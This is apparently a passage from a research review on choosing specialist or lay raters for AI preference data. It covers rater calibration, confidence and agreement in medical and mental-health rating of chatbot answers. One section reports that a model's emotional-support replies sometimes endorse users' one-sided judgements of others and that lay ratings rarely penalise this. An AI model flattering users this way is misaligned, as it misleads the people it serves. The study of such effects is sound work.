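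Errors in preference data may not average out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistencies in two datasets leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Specialists would help only if their inconsistencies were smaller or leaned in a less damaging direction.

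Some developers select preference raters by background. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a dataset whose raters needed a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering experience for code. Comparing the science and code parts with the general part would not isolate the effect of expertise, because the questions differ too.

The MultiPref dataset is better suited to a fair test because each pair of answers has two labels from specialists and two from ordinary raters, across 5,323 prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) used it to train reward models, but on a random mix of the two groups' labels. Researchers could instead train one model on each group's labels and test both on answers whose quality they can check independently, such as code that has to pass tests.

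## Confidence studies: how well specialists know when they are right

A developer can ask raters how sure they are of each label, which takes a few seconds and needs no reference standard. If raters know when they are right, the developer could keep the confident labels and send only the doubtful ones to someone else. Specialists would then be worth paying more, even where their average accuracy is ordinary, if they can tell better than other raters which of their labels are right.

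### Calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated rater who says they are 80% sure is right 80% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to be more confident on correct answers than on wrong ones.

Suppose two raters each label 75 of 100 items correctly. The first reports 75% confidence every time, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the developer find the 25 wrong labels. The second reports 99% confidence on every correct label and 85% on every wrong one. This rater is overconfident by about 20 points on average, but a developer who rechecked every label with confidence below 90% would find all 25 mistakes.

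Poor calibration is therefore the easier problem to fix. With enough gold items, a developer can measure how often a rater who says 85% is right, and use that figure instead. This correction can't help with the first rater, whose confidence never varies.

Uncorrected overconfidence can reduce label accuracy when a developer weights votes by raters' stated confidence. A rater who says 90% and is right 75% of the time is overconfident by 15 points. Under the log-odds rule, a developer who believes the 90% gives this rater twice the weight they should have. If two other 75% raters label the same items independently, an equal vote among the three is right 84.4% of the time. With the doubled weight, the other two together can only tie with the overconfident rater, and accuracy drops to 79.7% if a coin toss settles ties.

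Professionals can be poorly calibrated and still discriminate between their right and wrong answers. Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues (2023), in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, gave 898 French-speaking medical students and doctors an online quiz about vaccine efficacy, p values and test results. For most questions, participants recorded their answer and their confidence together on a slider that ran from sure a claim was incorrect to sure it was correct. They got many answers wrong and were overconfident, but their confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones to a substantial degree. The participants were volunteers and the subject was statistics, so the result may not carry over to diagnosis. Lakhlifi and colleagues note that earlier medical studies mostly measured calibration and rarely looked at discrimination.

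### How closely confidence tracks accuracy

The broadest evidence on professionals again comes from mental health. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies in which 1,485 clinicians made judgements, such as diagnoses or predictions of violence, and rated their confidence in them. Confidence and accuracy correlated at 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.24).

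If confidence and accuracy both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.15 means that the more confident of two clinicians is also the more accurate about 55% of the time (interval 52% to 58%). Miller and colleagues reasonably conclude that confidence matches accuracy better than the field had assumed, but confidence is still a weak guide to accuracy. A correlation also doesn't measure overconfidence, because it would stay the same if every clinician added 20 points to their stated confidence.

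The correlation varied considerably between studies. It was weakest when clinicians made repeated judgements, which is a concern for labelling, and stronger when they worked from written materials. Miller and colleagues also found signs that journals had favoured small studies with weak or negative results, so the true correlation may be somewhat higher than 0.15. The German study of wound photographs also found a modest link.

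Confidence can also rise for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In a 1965 experiment, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp had 32 participants read a patient's case study in four parts and answer questions about the patient after each part. According to the textbook chapter *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, they grew more confident with every part, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. By the end, more than 90% were overconfident. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, cite the experiment as evidence that more information can increase overconfidence.

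In labelling jobs with long source material, such as patient files, a developer who gives raters the whole file instead of a one-page extract may get more confident labels that are no more accurate. However, Oskamp's experiment used only one patient, and a longer file helps if it contains the laboratory result that settles the diagnosis.

Difficulty ought to lower confidence, but it may barely do so. Meyer and colleagues (2013) asked 118 US general internists to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians received the information in stages, starting with the patient's history, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10 at each stage:

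| | Easier cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 55.3% | 5.8% |
| Average confidence | 7.2 out of 10 | 6.4 out of 10 |

The physicians' accuracy was almost 50 percentage points lower on the harder cases than on the easier ones, but their confidence was less than one point out of ten lower. If a 7 on the scale means 70% sure, they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. They may not have used the scale that way, and two hard cases are a small sample. But a developer who sent only low-confidence diagnoses for review would have missed most of the errors on the two harder cases. More confident physicians also asked for fewer additional tests, which made them less likely to discover a mistake.

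### Are specialists especially overconfident?

The solar-panel researchers suspected that their experienced raters were overconfident but did not measure it. Many people believe that expertise causes overconfidence, and some studies seem to support this.

Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 cancer researchers to forecast whether other laboratories would get the same results when they repeated published mouse experiments. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeat would find a statistically significant effect. Results were available for five of the six repeats, and none succeeded.

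Benjamin and colleagues recruited each researcher through work related to at least one of the experiments, so they could compare forecasts inside and outside a researcher's own area. Researchers gave a chance of 75% or more in 63% of forecasts inside their area and 51% of those outside it. They gave a chance of 25% or less in 8% of forecasts inside their area and 15% of those outside it. They were therefore more optimistic about their own area, rather than more extreme in both directions.

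Benjamin and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Researchers' forecasts of statistical significance had an average Brier score of 0.61 inside their own area and 0.52 outside it. The difference of 0.09 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.15, which includes zero, so specialisation may not have reduced accuracy.

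Because every experiment failed, the study can't distinguish overconfidence from optimism. If all five had succeeded, the same optimistic specialists would have scored best. Other comparisons in the study favour expertise. On the experiments that both groups forecast, researchers predicted significance more accurately than trainees (0.43 against 0.51), although the two groups reported almost the same confidence (77% and 76%). Researchers with more citations were also more accurate. But among the researchers, greater confidence was associated with less accurate forecasts.

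In *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, experienced nurses and nursing students assessed patients' risk in a realistic simulation. The experienced nurses were generally overconfident, while the students tended to be underconfident, and the difference was statistically significant.

The evidence on invented terms is more striking but mostly concerns people who consider themselves experts. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) found that the more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about nonexistent financial concepts, regardless of how much they actually knew. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 participants rated their knowledge of 15 terms, including three made-up ones such as "annualized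 credit".

In another experiment, Atir and colleagues showed that feeling expert is enough to make people claim knowledge they don't have. They gave some people, chosen at random, an easy quiz about famous US cities, which made them feel knowledgeable about geography without teaching them much. These people then claimed more familiarity with non-existent places than people who had taken a hard quiz or no quiz.

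The same three researchers found the opposite pattern for real knowledge. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) pooled 17 studies and found that the more people knew about a topic, the less they claimed to know its invented terms. The effect was modest, and strongest among people who saw themselves as experts. Comparisons of experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology gave similar results. This gives developers a reason to test raters' knowledge, perhaps including a few invented terms, rather than recruit by self-description.

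#### Narrower ranges, closer to the truth

The cleanest comparison of specialists with other people is an experiment by McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2008). They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego and 43 information technology professionals the same 40 questions. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. This design cancels out general differences between the groups, such as age or caution.

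For each question, participants had to give a range that they were 90% sure contained the right answer. If they were well calibrated, 90% of their ranges would contain it. On questions with percentage answers, 44% of ranges did so when people answered in their own field and 41% when they answered outside it, a difference that was not statistically significant. On questions about quantities, such as the number of students enrolled, people did slightly better in their own field (43% against 36%), and the difference was statistically significant.

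Experts and novices were both extremely overconfident, but the experts' ranges were more useful. The middle of an expert's range was closer to the truth on both kinds of question, and on the percentage questions the range was also narrower. If the true answer is 36%, a novice's "10% to 40%" and an expert's "30% to 38%" both contain it, but the expert's range is much more informative to a developer. In this experiment, experts' ranges missed the truth about as often as novices' because their narrower width roughly offset their better centring.

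McKenzie and colleagues then described the task to 136 other students, who predicted that experts' ranges for the percentage questions would contain the true value 75% of the time. People may therefore trust experts' confidence too much, even when the experts are no more overconfident than anyone else.

#### Confidence in wrong answers

Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, tested experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their correct answers, but they were at least as confident in their wrong answers as the non-experts were in theirs.

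An invented example shows how this can happen. A novice is right on 50% of items and says "70% sure" every time, which is 20 points too high. An expert is right on 80% of items and says "85% sure" when right and "75% sure" when wrong. The expert's average confidence is 83%, only three points too high, yet the expert is more confident than the novice on every item, including the wrong ones. *The Overconfidence Game*, a summary of the research by the John Templeton Foundation, which funded it, says that getting more answers right could explain the experts' lower overconfidence.

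The general claim that specialists are especially overconfident is therefore weakly supported. Han and Dunning's narrower finding is more relevant to labelling, because a developer who reviews only the labels that raters are unsure about will miss the mistakes that specialists make confidently.

### Hard items make almost anyone look overconfident

Specialists may appear overconfident partly because the items are difficult. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people are most overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect.

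A rater's measured overconfidence can change with the difficulty of the items, even if the rater's behaviour doesn't. A rater who says "70% sure" about everything, but is right on 90% of easy items and 50% of hard ones, is underconfident by 20 points on the easy items and overconfident by 20 on the hard ones. If a researcher tests crowd workers on the easy items and specialists on the hard ones, the specialists will look much more overconfident even if both groups are equally bad at judging their own accuracy.

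Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, found a clear hard-easy effect when 61 final-year medical students in Brazil diagnosed 12 photographs of skin conditions:

| | Six easier photographs | Six harder photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.1% | 19.9% |
| Confidence | 67.7% | 55.9% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | about −1 point | 36 points |

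Costa Filho and colleagues sorted the photographs into easier and harder halves using these same students' results. This slightly exaggerates the effect, because some photographs will have ended up in the harder half by chance. But with 61 students, chance can't explain much of a 49-point gap in accuracy.

Giving everyone the same items doesn't remove the effect, because an item that is hard for a student may be easy for a dermatologist. The less skilled group should then look more overconfident, as it did in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (2026), where participants matched images to diagnoses supported by biopsies. Medical students were less accurate than doctors in specialist training and board-certified dermatologists, who did about equally well. The students were also less confident than the board-certified dermatologists, but not by enough to match their lower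 accuracy, so they were the most overconfident of the three groups.

The cancer forecasts also fit this explanation. None of the published results held up, so the questions were very hard for anyone who generally trusts published results, and both researchers and trainees did badly. The experienced nurses fit less easily, because they had worked in the same kind of simulation as the students. Long practice may have raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

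Developers tend to send specialists the items that other raters find hardest, so they should expect more overconfidence on those items. They should not take it as evidence that specialists are worse at judging their own accuracy. A fairer test compares raters on items that each group labels with similar accuracy.

### Whether feedback or reflection helps

Developers could try to reduce raters' overconfidence by showing them the right answers to gold items. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of feedback on 69 trainee general practitioners in Rotterdam. All of them diagnosed 12 written cases and rated their confidence. A randomly chosen half saw the correct diagnosis after each case.

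Feedback did not significantly improve calibration. On a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 is complete overconfidence, the feedback group averaged 0.15 and the others 0.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, ignoring direction, was slightly larger with feedback (0.46 against 0.42), also not a significant difference.

The detailed results suggest why. These are the average confidence ratings on a nine-point scale:

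| | Correct diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 6.49 | 5.30 | 1.19 |
| With feedback | 5.90 | 5.11 | 0.79 |

People who saw their mistakes seem to have become more cautious about every case, especially the ones they had right. If anything, their confidence became a worse guide to which of their judgments were correct. A developer who looked only at average overconfidence would have recorded a small improvement.

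Kuhn and colleagues followed up an experiment by Nederhand and colleagues, in which feedback on three cases did improve the calibration of medical experts and students. Those cases were fairly easy, and participants who learn that they are usually right can improve their calibration just by giving every case a high confidence rating, which would not help a developer find the wrong labels.

Twelve cases may be too few. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* cites research in which large amounts of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback did reduce overconfidence, but adds that everyday life rarely provides such feedback. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that feedback should also cover how a physician reached the diagnosis, because the physician can't tell from the right answer alone which warning signs they missed.

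Reflection seems to improve accuracy more than it improves people's sense of when they are right. In the Brazilian experiment, all the students gave a first diagnosis within 30 seconds. One group then spent three and a half minutes on each photograph listing the features for and against their diagnosis and two alternatives. The other group did a crossword. Afterwards, the students who had reflected were right on 49.7% of photographs and the others on 38.4%.

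About half of that 11-point gap existed before anyone reflected, and Costa Filho and colleagues assigned students by hospital rotation rather than at random. The reflecting group improved by 3.8 points while the crossword group fell by 2.1, so the benefit was probably nearer six points. Overconfidence hardly differed between the groups, at 15 and 20 points, and students in both groups were unable to predict how many of the 12 photographs they had diagnosed correctly. A developer who can allow several extra minutes per item might get better labels from this procedure, but shouldn't expect better confidence ratings.

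### Combining labels by stated confidence

When two raters disagree, a developer could keep the label of whoever is more confident. Koriat (2012) tested this rule in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* Participants answered two-choice questions and stated their confidence without talking to each other. Koriat adjusted the confidence ratings so that everyone had the same average and spread, then paired participants and took the more confident answer on each item.

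In the first experiment, 38 people decided which of two briefly shown displays contained an odd item. In a later one, participants judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and Koriat deliberately included pairs that most people get wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Items | More accurate member of each pair | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
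|---|---|---|---|
| Odd item in a display | 67.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| Lines and shapes that most people judged correctly | 82.5% | 85.9% | 79.2% |
| Lines and shapes that most people judged wrongly | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% |

On ordinary items, choosing the more confident member's answer did two or three points better than relying on the better member of the pair. On items that misled most people, this method did worse than relying on either member, and choosing the less confident answer worked better.

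On ordinary items, choosing the more confident person's answer improves accuracy only when the two people disagree, and even then it is only slightly better than a coin toss. If the two people in the first experiment made independent errors, they disagreed on about 44% of items, and the more confident one was right on about 56% of those. Taking the answer of the most confident of three people raised accuracy to 71.9%. A majority vote of three equally accurate people would reach about 75% if their errors were independent, so a developer who already has three labels may do at least as well with a vote.

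Koriat's explanation is that confidence tracks how many people give an answer rather than whether it is correct. People who answer a question draw on a sample of cues, most of which they share with everyone else, and feel confident when the cues in their sample point the same way. The people who give the popular answer are therefore the most confident, even when the shared cues are misleading and the answer is wrong. For example, someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia is likely to be surer than someone who thinks it is Canberra. Koriat developed the argument further in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015).

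Stated confidence is therefore a poor remedy for shared mistakes. A majority vote already fails on misleading items, and weighting it by confidence would push it further towards the popular answer. Reversing the weighting would require a developer to know which items are misleading. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig, quoted by the British Psychological Society, called it an open question whether any cues identify these items in advance.

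Koriat's participants judged simple images and answered general knowledge questions, and those in the first experiment of the 2012 paper were undergraduates, according to its supplement. But if the explanation is right, specialists should be most confident where their profession agrees, including where it is wrong. For example, physicians who all follow the same outdated dosing guideline would be confident in it.

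Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), whose experiment on the odd-item task prompted Koriat's, let pairs discuss their disagreements. Pairs with similar visual ability did better together than their better member did alone, but pairs with very different ability did worse than that member. When a specialist is paired with a crowd worker, the crowd worker's "90% sure" may deserve much less trust than the specialist's. Koriat's adjustment would not solve this, because giving everyone the same average confidence also removes the justified part of a specialist's confidence.

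It is safer to measure how well each rater's confidence matches their accuracy before using it. If a rater says "90% sure" on 100 gold items and gets 75 right, the developer can treat that rater's "90%" as 75%, with a margin of error of about eight points. The gold items need to include some that ordinary raters confidently get wrong, or the measured figure will be too high for the items where it matters. Low confidence is still a simple reason to ask for a second label. But the developer should also have someone with different training check a random sample of the confident labels, since raters will probably be confident when they make a mistake that their whole profession shares.

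## Specialist ratings of language model answers

A reply to a person in distress cannot be checked against a known correct answer the way a diagnosis from a retinal photograph can. Researchers who study ratings of chatbot answers therefore mostly measure whether specialists agree with one another. Agreement does not prove that specialists are right, but if they disagree widely, a developer who hires only one will get labels that depend heavily on which one they hire.

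### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers to invented messages about mental health problems. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote 90 answers each. The messages varied in severity and directness. In one version of a message about alcohol, the user admits to drinking more, while in another the user only hints at it by mentioning an after-work routine that has become "elaborate".

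The psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the severity of any harm it might cause. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and discussing practice ratings. They then scored the answers separately, without knowing which model had written each one.

Agreement among the three psychiatrists was poor. The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors, so real differences between answers never accounted for more than 30% of the variation in scores. The psychiatrist with four years of clinical experience gave the highest average score, 4.19. The other two, with 13 and eight years, averaged 3.76 and 3.64, but three people are far too few to link generosity to seniority.

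Despite these low figures, a typical score was only about half a point from the average of the three psychiatrists' scores. The ICC is also low when most answers are of similar quality, because raters then have little real difference to detect. The version that Jafari and colleagues used also counts it as disagreement when one rater is consistently stricter than the others. A developer could partly correct for this by adjusting for each rater's average.

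Raters disagreed more on some of the most dangerous subjects. Their scores were 0.598 points from the panel's average on answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 on self-harm, compared with 0.461 on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They disagreed most, by a small margin, on answers about hallucinations, at 0.602. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different levels of risk and disagree about how directive a chatbot should be in a crisis.

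The gap in disagreement between suicide and ADHD is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26. Suicide was also one of the most disputed of the ten categories and ADHD the least disputed, and comparing extremes makes a chance difference look more significant than it is. The study gives good evidence that psychiatrists do not agree more when the stakes are high, but weaker evidence that they agree less.

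### A dispute over disclaimers

The lowest ICC, 0.087, was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers how clearly the chatbot explains its limits and advises professional help. One psychiatrist, Rater C, scored 332 of the 360 answers (92%) as 2. Rater A mostly gave scores from 3 to 5.

Rater C did this on principle. In an interview afterwards, C said an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. C thought this reminder was essential because a chatbot can't determine how isolated its users are or what help they can get. Rater A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested seeing a professional.

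The wording of the scale probably made the dispute worse. A score of 2 meant the answer had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans. A score of 4 meant it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care where needed. An answer that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither description. A developer could instead ask two yes-or-no questions, one on whether the answer contains a disclaimer and one on whether it recommends professional care. Psychiatrists would probably agree on whether an answer contains a disclaimer, even if they disagreed about whether it should.

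Jafari and colleagues argue that each psychiatrist applied a coherent clinical philosophy: A put safety first, B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and C emphasised cultural context. The scores do not fit this account perfectly. The researchers take C's high averages on the two harm factors (4.73 and 4.78) to mean that C saw more danger in the answers than the others did, but a 5 on their scale means no foreseeable harm. Either C considered the answers almost harmless, which doesn't fit the researchers' description, or C read the scale backwards by mistake.

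### How many specialists an average needs

A developer can make scores more reliable by averaging several raters. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters if a single rater's reliability is r:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Real differences between answers remain when a developer averages the scores, while the raters' individual deviations partly cancel out. With all eight factors pooled, the psychiatrists' ICC was 0.269, so the formula gives (3 × 0.269) / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525 for the average of three. Solving for k gives the number of raters needed to reach a chosen reliability:

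k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

To reach 0.80, a developer would need about eleven psychiatrists. The number varies greatly by factor:

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Psychiatrists needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 21 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 18 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 16 |
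| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 16 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 12 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 11 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 10 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 11 |

The pooled figure is probably too favourable because pooling counts differences between factors as real variation. The eight separate ICCs average 0.21, and a developer would need about 15 psychiatrists to raise that to 0.80.

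A study with a larger panel found similar figures for counselling specialists. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists rate 18 Japanese counselling sessions in which language models played both counsellor and client. Eleven of the specialists had at least ten years of counselling experience. A single specialist's ICC was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four of the five scales.

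Kiuchi and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.79 to 0.84 for averaged scores on those four scales, but these figures would hold only if all 15 specialists had rated every session, and just eight to ten did. For nine raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.69 to 0.76, which is still much higher than the reliability of a single specialist's scores.

The fifth scale measured how well the counsellor responded when the client argued against changing. Its ICC was 0.03, and averaging nine raters would raise it only to 0.22. The simulated clients were so compliant that they rarely argued, so the specialists had little to judge. A developer would have wasted money on extra raters for this scale and should have changed the simulated clients instead.

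### What an average can hide

Jafari and colleagues object that averaging treats a dispute about standards as noise. A model trained on such averages would learn a compromise that no rater chose. For example, if Rater A gives an answer 4 for boundaries and Rater C gives it 2, the average is 3. On their scale, a 3 means a partial disclaimer, which neither psychiatrist reported seeing.

The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how closely one panel's average would match that of another panel drawn from the same profession, so it does not resolve this objection. Forty-two psychiatrists could give a highly reliable average on boundaries, but that average would still depend on how many of them shared C's view.

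The harm done by the compromise depends on how the developer uses the scores. In the counselling study, the panel's averages clearly separated two versions of the same model. One had only a minimal instruction. The other had to follow a structured sequence of questions and reflect twice on what the client had said before asking anything. The structured version scored 0.83 points higher for overall quality and 1.11 higher for partnership. A developer choosing between the two could have relied on the averages, even though individual specialists agreed poorly with one another. The compromise is a more serious problem when a model learns from the scores of individual answers.

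Jafari and colleagues recommend asking specialists to state their clinical approach before they start rating, and keeping their ratings separate. They also suggest treating disagreement as a reason for human review. They doubt that longer discussion would help, since it might produce conformity rather than better judgement.

The evidence that the disagreement is principled comes from only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. Each rated every answer once, so the study didn't measure how consistently each psychiatrist would score the same answer. The interviews took place after the ratings, and people can find coherent reasons for inconsistent choices after the fact. Jafari and colleagues call the study an "existence proof" and ask for replication with other panels.

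### Narrower questions produce more agreement

Other mental health studies have reached much better agreement by asking narrower questions. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied answers to people describing delusions or hallucinations. They consulted three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists, then wrote seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer validates the delusion or fails to suggest professional help. They tried these on three practice cases and rewrote the questions that caused disagreement.

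Two raters then applied the seven questions to 64 answers and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. Reese and colleagues cite an earlier study by Moore and colleagues in which two raters reached 0.96, using a single yes-or-no question tailored to each message. So raters can agree well in mental health. In Reese and colleagues' study, the clinicians' expertise shaped the questions that the raters applied.

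But writing narrower questions can also settle a dispute before the rating starts. One of the seven questions asks whether an answer gives any actionable advice, because nobody has shown that language models can advise people with psychosis safely. On Jafari and colleagues' scale, by contrast, a tailored step-by-step plan earned the top score for actionability. Raters could agree almost perfectly under each set of rules, yet reward different behaviour under one than under the other. The people who write the questions choose which behaviour is rewarded, so a developer who wants several clinical views represented needs to include them when the questions are written.

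### What lay raters miss

Lay people often rate chatbot answers, and their preferences may matter more than a specialist's if the product is for them. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lay raters notice the same things in emotional support as people with clinical training. In the study, GPT-5.6 answered Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no set role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

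Raters looked for three kinds of behaviour. "Soothe" meant comforting the user, "reframe" meant offering another way to see the situation, and "endorse" meant agreeing with the user's version of events or judgement of other people. If someone writes that their sister forgot their birthday because she is selfish, an answer can acknowledge the hurt without agreeing that the sister is selfish.

Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme each rated 60 answers. Ninety-four US adults rated a set of 90 that included those 60, with about three people per answer. Chi and colleagues then checked how often the lay majority identified behaviour that both trained raters had marked as present, and how often it correctly marked behaviour as absent:

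| Behaviour | Present: lay majority noticed it | Absent: lay majority agreed | Agreement between the two trained raters (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 59% | 0.80 |
| Reframe | 67% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Endorse | 60% | 86% | 0.40 |

The lay majority missed 12 of the 30 confirmed endorsements, and individual lay raters barely agreed with one another about endorsement (ICC 0.08). They rated the friend's answers (2.87 out of 4) and the therapist's (2.78) almost equally helpful, although across all the posts the friend endorsed more and reframed less. A reward model trained on lay ratings of helpfulness would therefore do little to discourage endorsement.

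The trained raters' advantage is less certain than it appears from these figures. Their own labels were the reference standard, and they agreed only moderately with each other on endorsement (95% confidence interval for kappa 0.04 to 0.64). The average lay score matched the average trained score about as well (0.41) as the two trained raters matched each other (0.40), although averaging favours the lay group. With only 30 confirmed endorsements, the lay majority's true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Chi and colleagues also did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone, and it may be the right response to someone who has been treated unfairly.

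### Physicians grading medical answers

In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, physicians judge whether an answer meets a written criterion instead of giving it a score. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time on the benchmark's own measure. They analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, usually two per case, and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

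Chance accounts for much of the agreement on the other cases. The physicians decided that the criterion was met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree on 65% of cases by chance. They agreed on about 78%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.38.

Few of these physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to the particular case, but this share includes real differences in answer quality as well as disagreement about it.

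Borgohain and Mariathas also found no effect of specialisation. Physicians disagreed about as often on cases inside their specialty as on cases outside it. This was a weak test, because the data did not record specialties. They inferred each physician's specialty from the kinds of cases that physician had graded, as classified by a language model.

Missing information had a clearer effect on disagreement. When a conversation left out relevant context or was ambiguously worded, the odds that raters disagreed were about 2.5 times as high as in cases with no uncertainty. The odds did not rise when medicine itself had no certain answer. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but adding a patient's age or medication to a question costs much less than hiring a subspecialist.

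#### Residents and senior physicians

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical cases, includes a rare comparison of raters by seniority. One group had 80 residents, who are still in specialist training, and ten attending physicians, who have completed it. The other had 39 attending physicians and six people of higher rank. Both groups judged the same answers from 11 models against the same criteria, and each group made 82,500 decisions.

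The junior group judged 51.0% of criteria met and the senior group 54.3%, so seniority made little difference to overall strictness. Their agreement, measured by an average of F1 for "met" and "not met", was 0.772. Because the two verdicts were about equally common, this means the groups agreed on close to 77% of decisions, a kappa of roughly 0.54. Seniority may have affected individual decisions, but a developer could not tell without also knowing how often residents agree with each other. There was also no independent outcome to show which group was right when they differed.

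#### Specialists and generalists

The evaluations of Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model from Google, compared specialists with generalists both as writers of answers and as raters. *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models* notes that physicians preferred the model's answers to other physicians' on eight of nine measures. *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal and colleagues, 2025) also describes a pilot study with real medical questions. Specialists preferred the model's answers to those of generalist physicians 65% of the time, but specialists' answers were preferred to the model's overall.

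Specialist and generalist raters both judged the model's answers to be as safe as physicians' answers. In this small study, specialisation made a clearer difference to the answers people wrote than to their safety ratings. Similar safety ratings do not show that generalists would catch the same errors as specialists.

### Professionals judging finished work

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's evaluation of models on real tasks from many occupations, asked professionals to rank pieces of work in their own field without knowing whether a person or a model had produced each one. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two professionals agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time.

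Professionals who agree with each other 71% of the time may each be right more often than that. Suppose one of two pieces of work is always truly better, and professionals choose it with the same probability p and make independent errors. Two of them then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.71 when p is about 82%. By the same reasoning, the automated grader would be right about 75% of the time, and a majority of three professionals about 92%. If professionals share biases, all three figures are too high. If some pairs are equally good, those pairs have no right choice.

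In more recent work, too, agreement between raters depended heavily on the form of the question. *MKA* (2026) used GDPval's measure of agreement on professional tasks, but had raters decide whether each piece of work met one specific criterion at a time, and they agreed 99.8% of the time. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders gave whole answers to business cases a percentage score, and only 46.7% of pairs of scores were within ten points of each other.

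Specialists can also disagree after long preparation. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), expert raters scored conversations for conflict resolution and project management. After several rounds of calibration, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.45 to 0.64. They were judging people's skills rather than a model's answers, but the task was similarly open-ended.

People without specialist knowledge sometimes agree about as well on general chatbot answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge the "quality" of answers and deliberately left that word undefined. The table sets the students beside the other groups for which a kappa is available or can be estimated:

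| Source | Raters | What they judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Three human raters | Whether work met one specific criterion | 0.996 |
| Reese and colleagues | Two human raters | Seven yes-or-no questions about safety | 0.80 |
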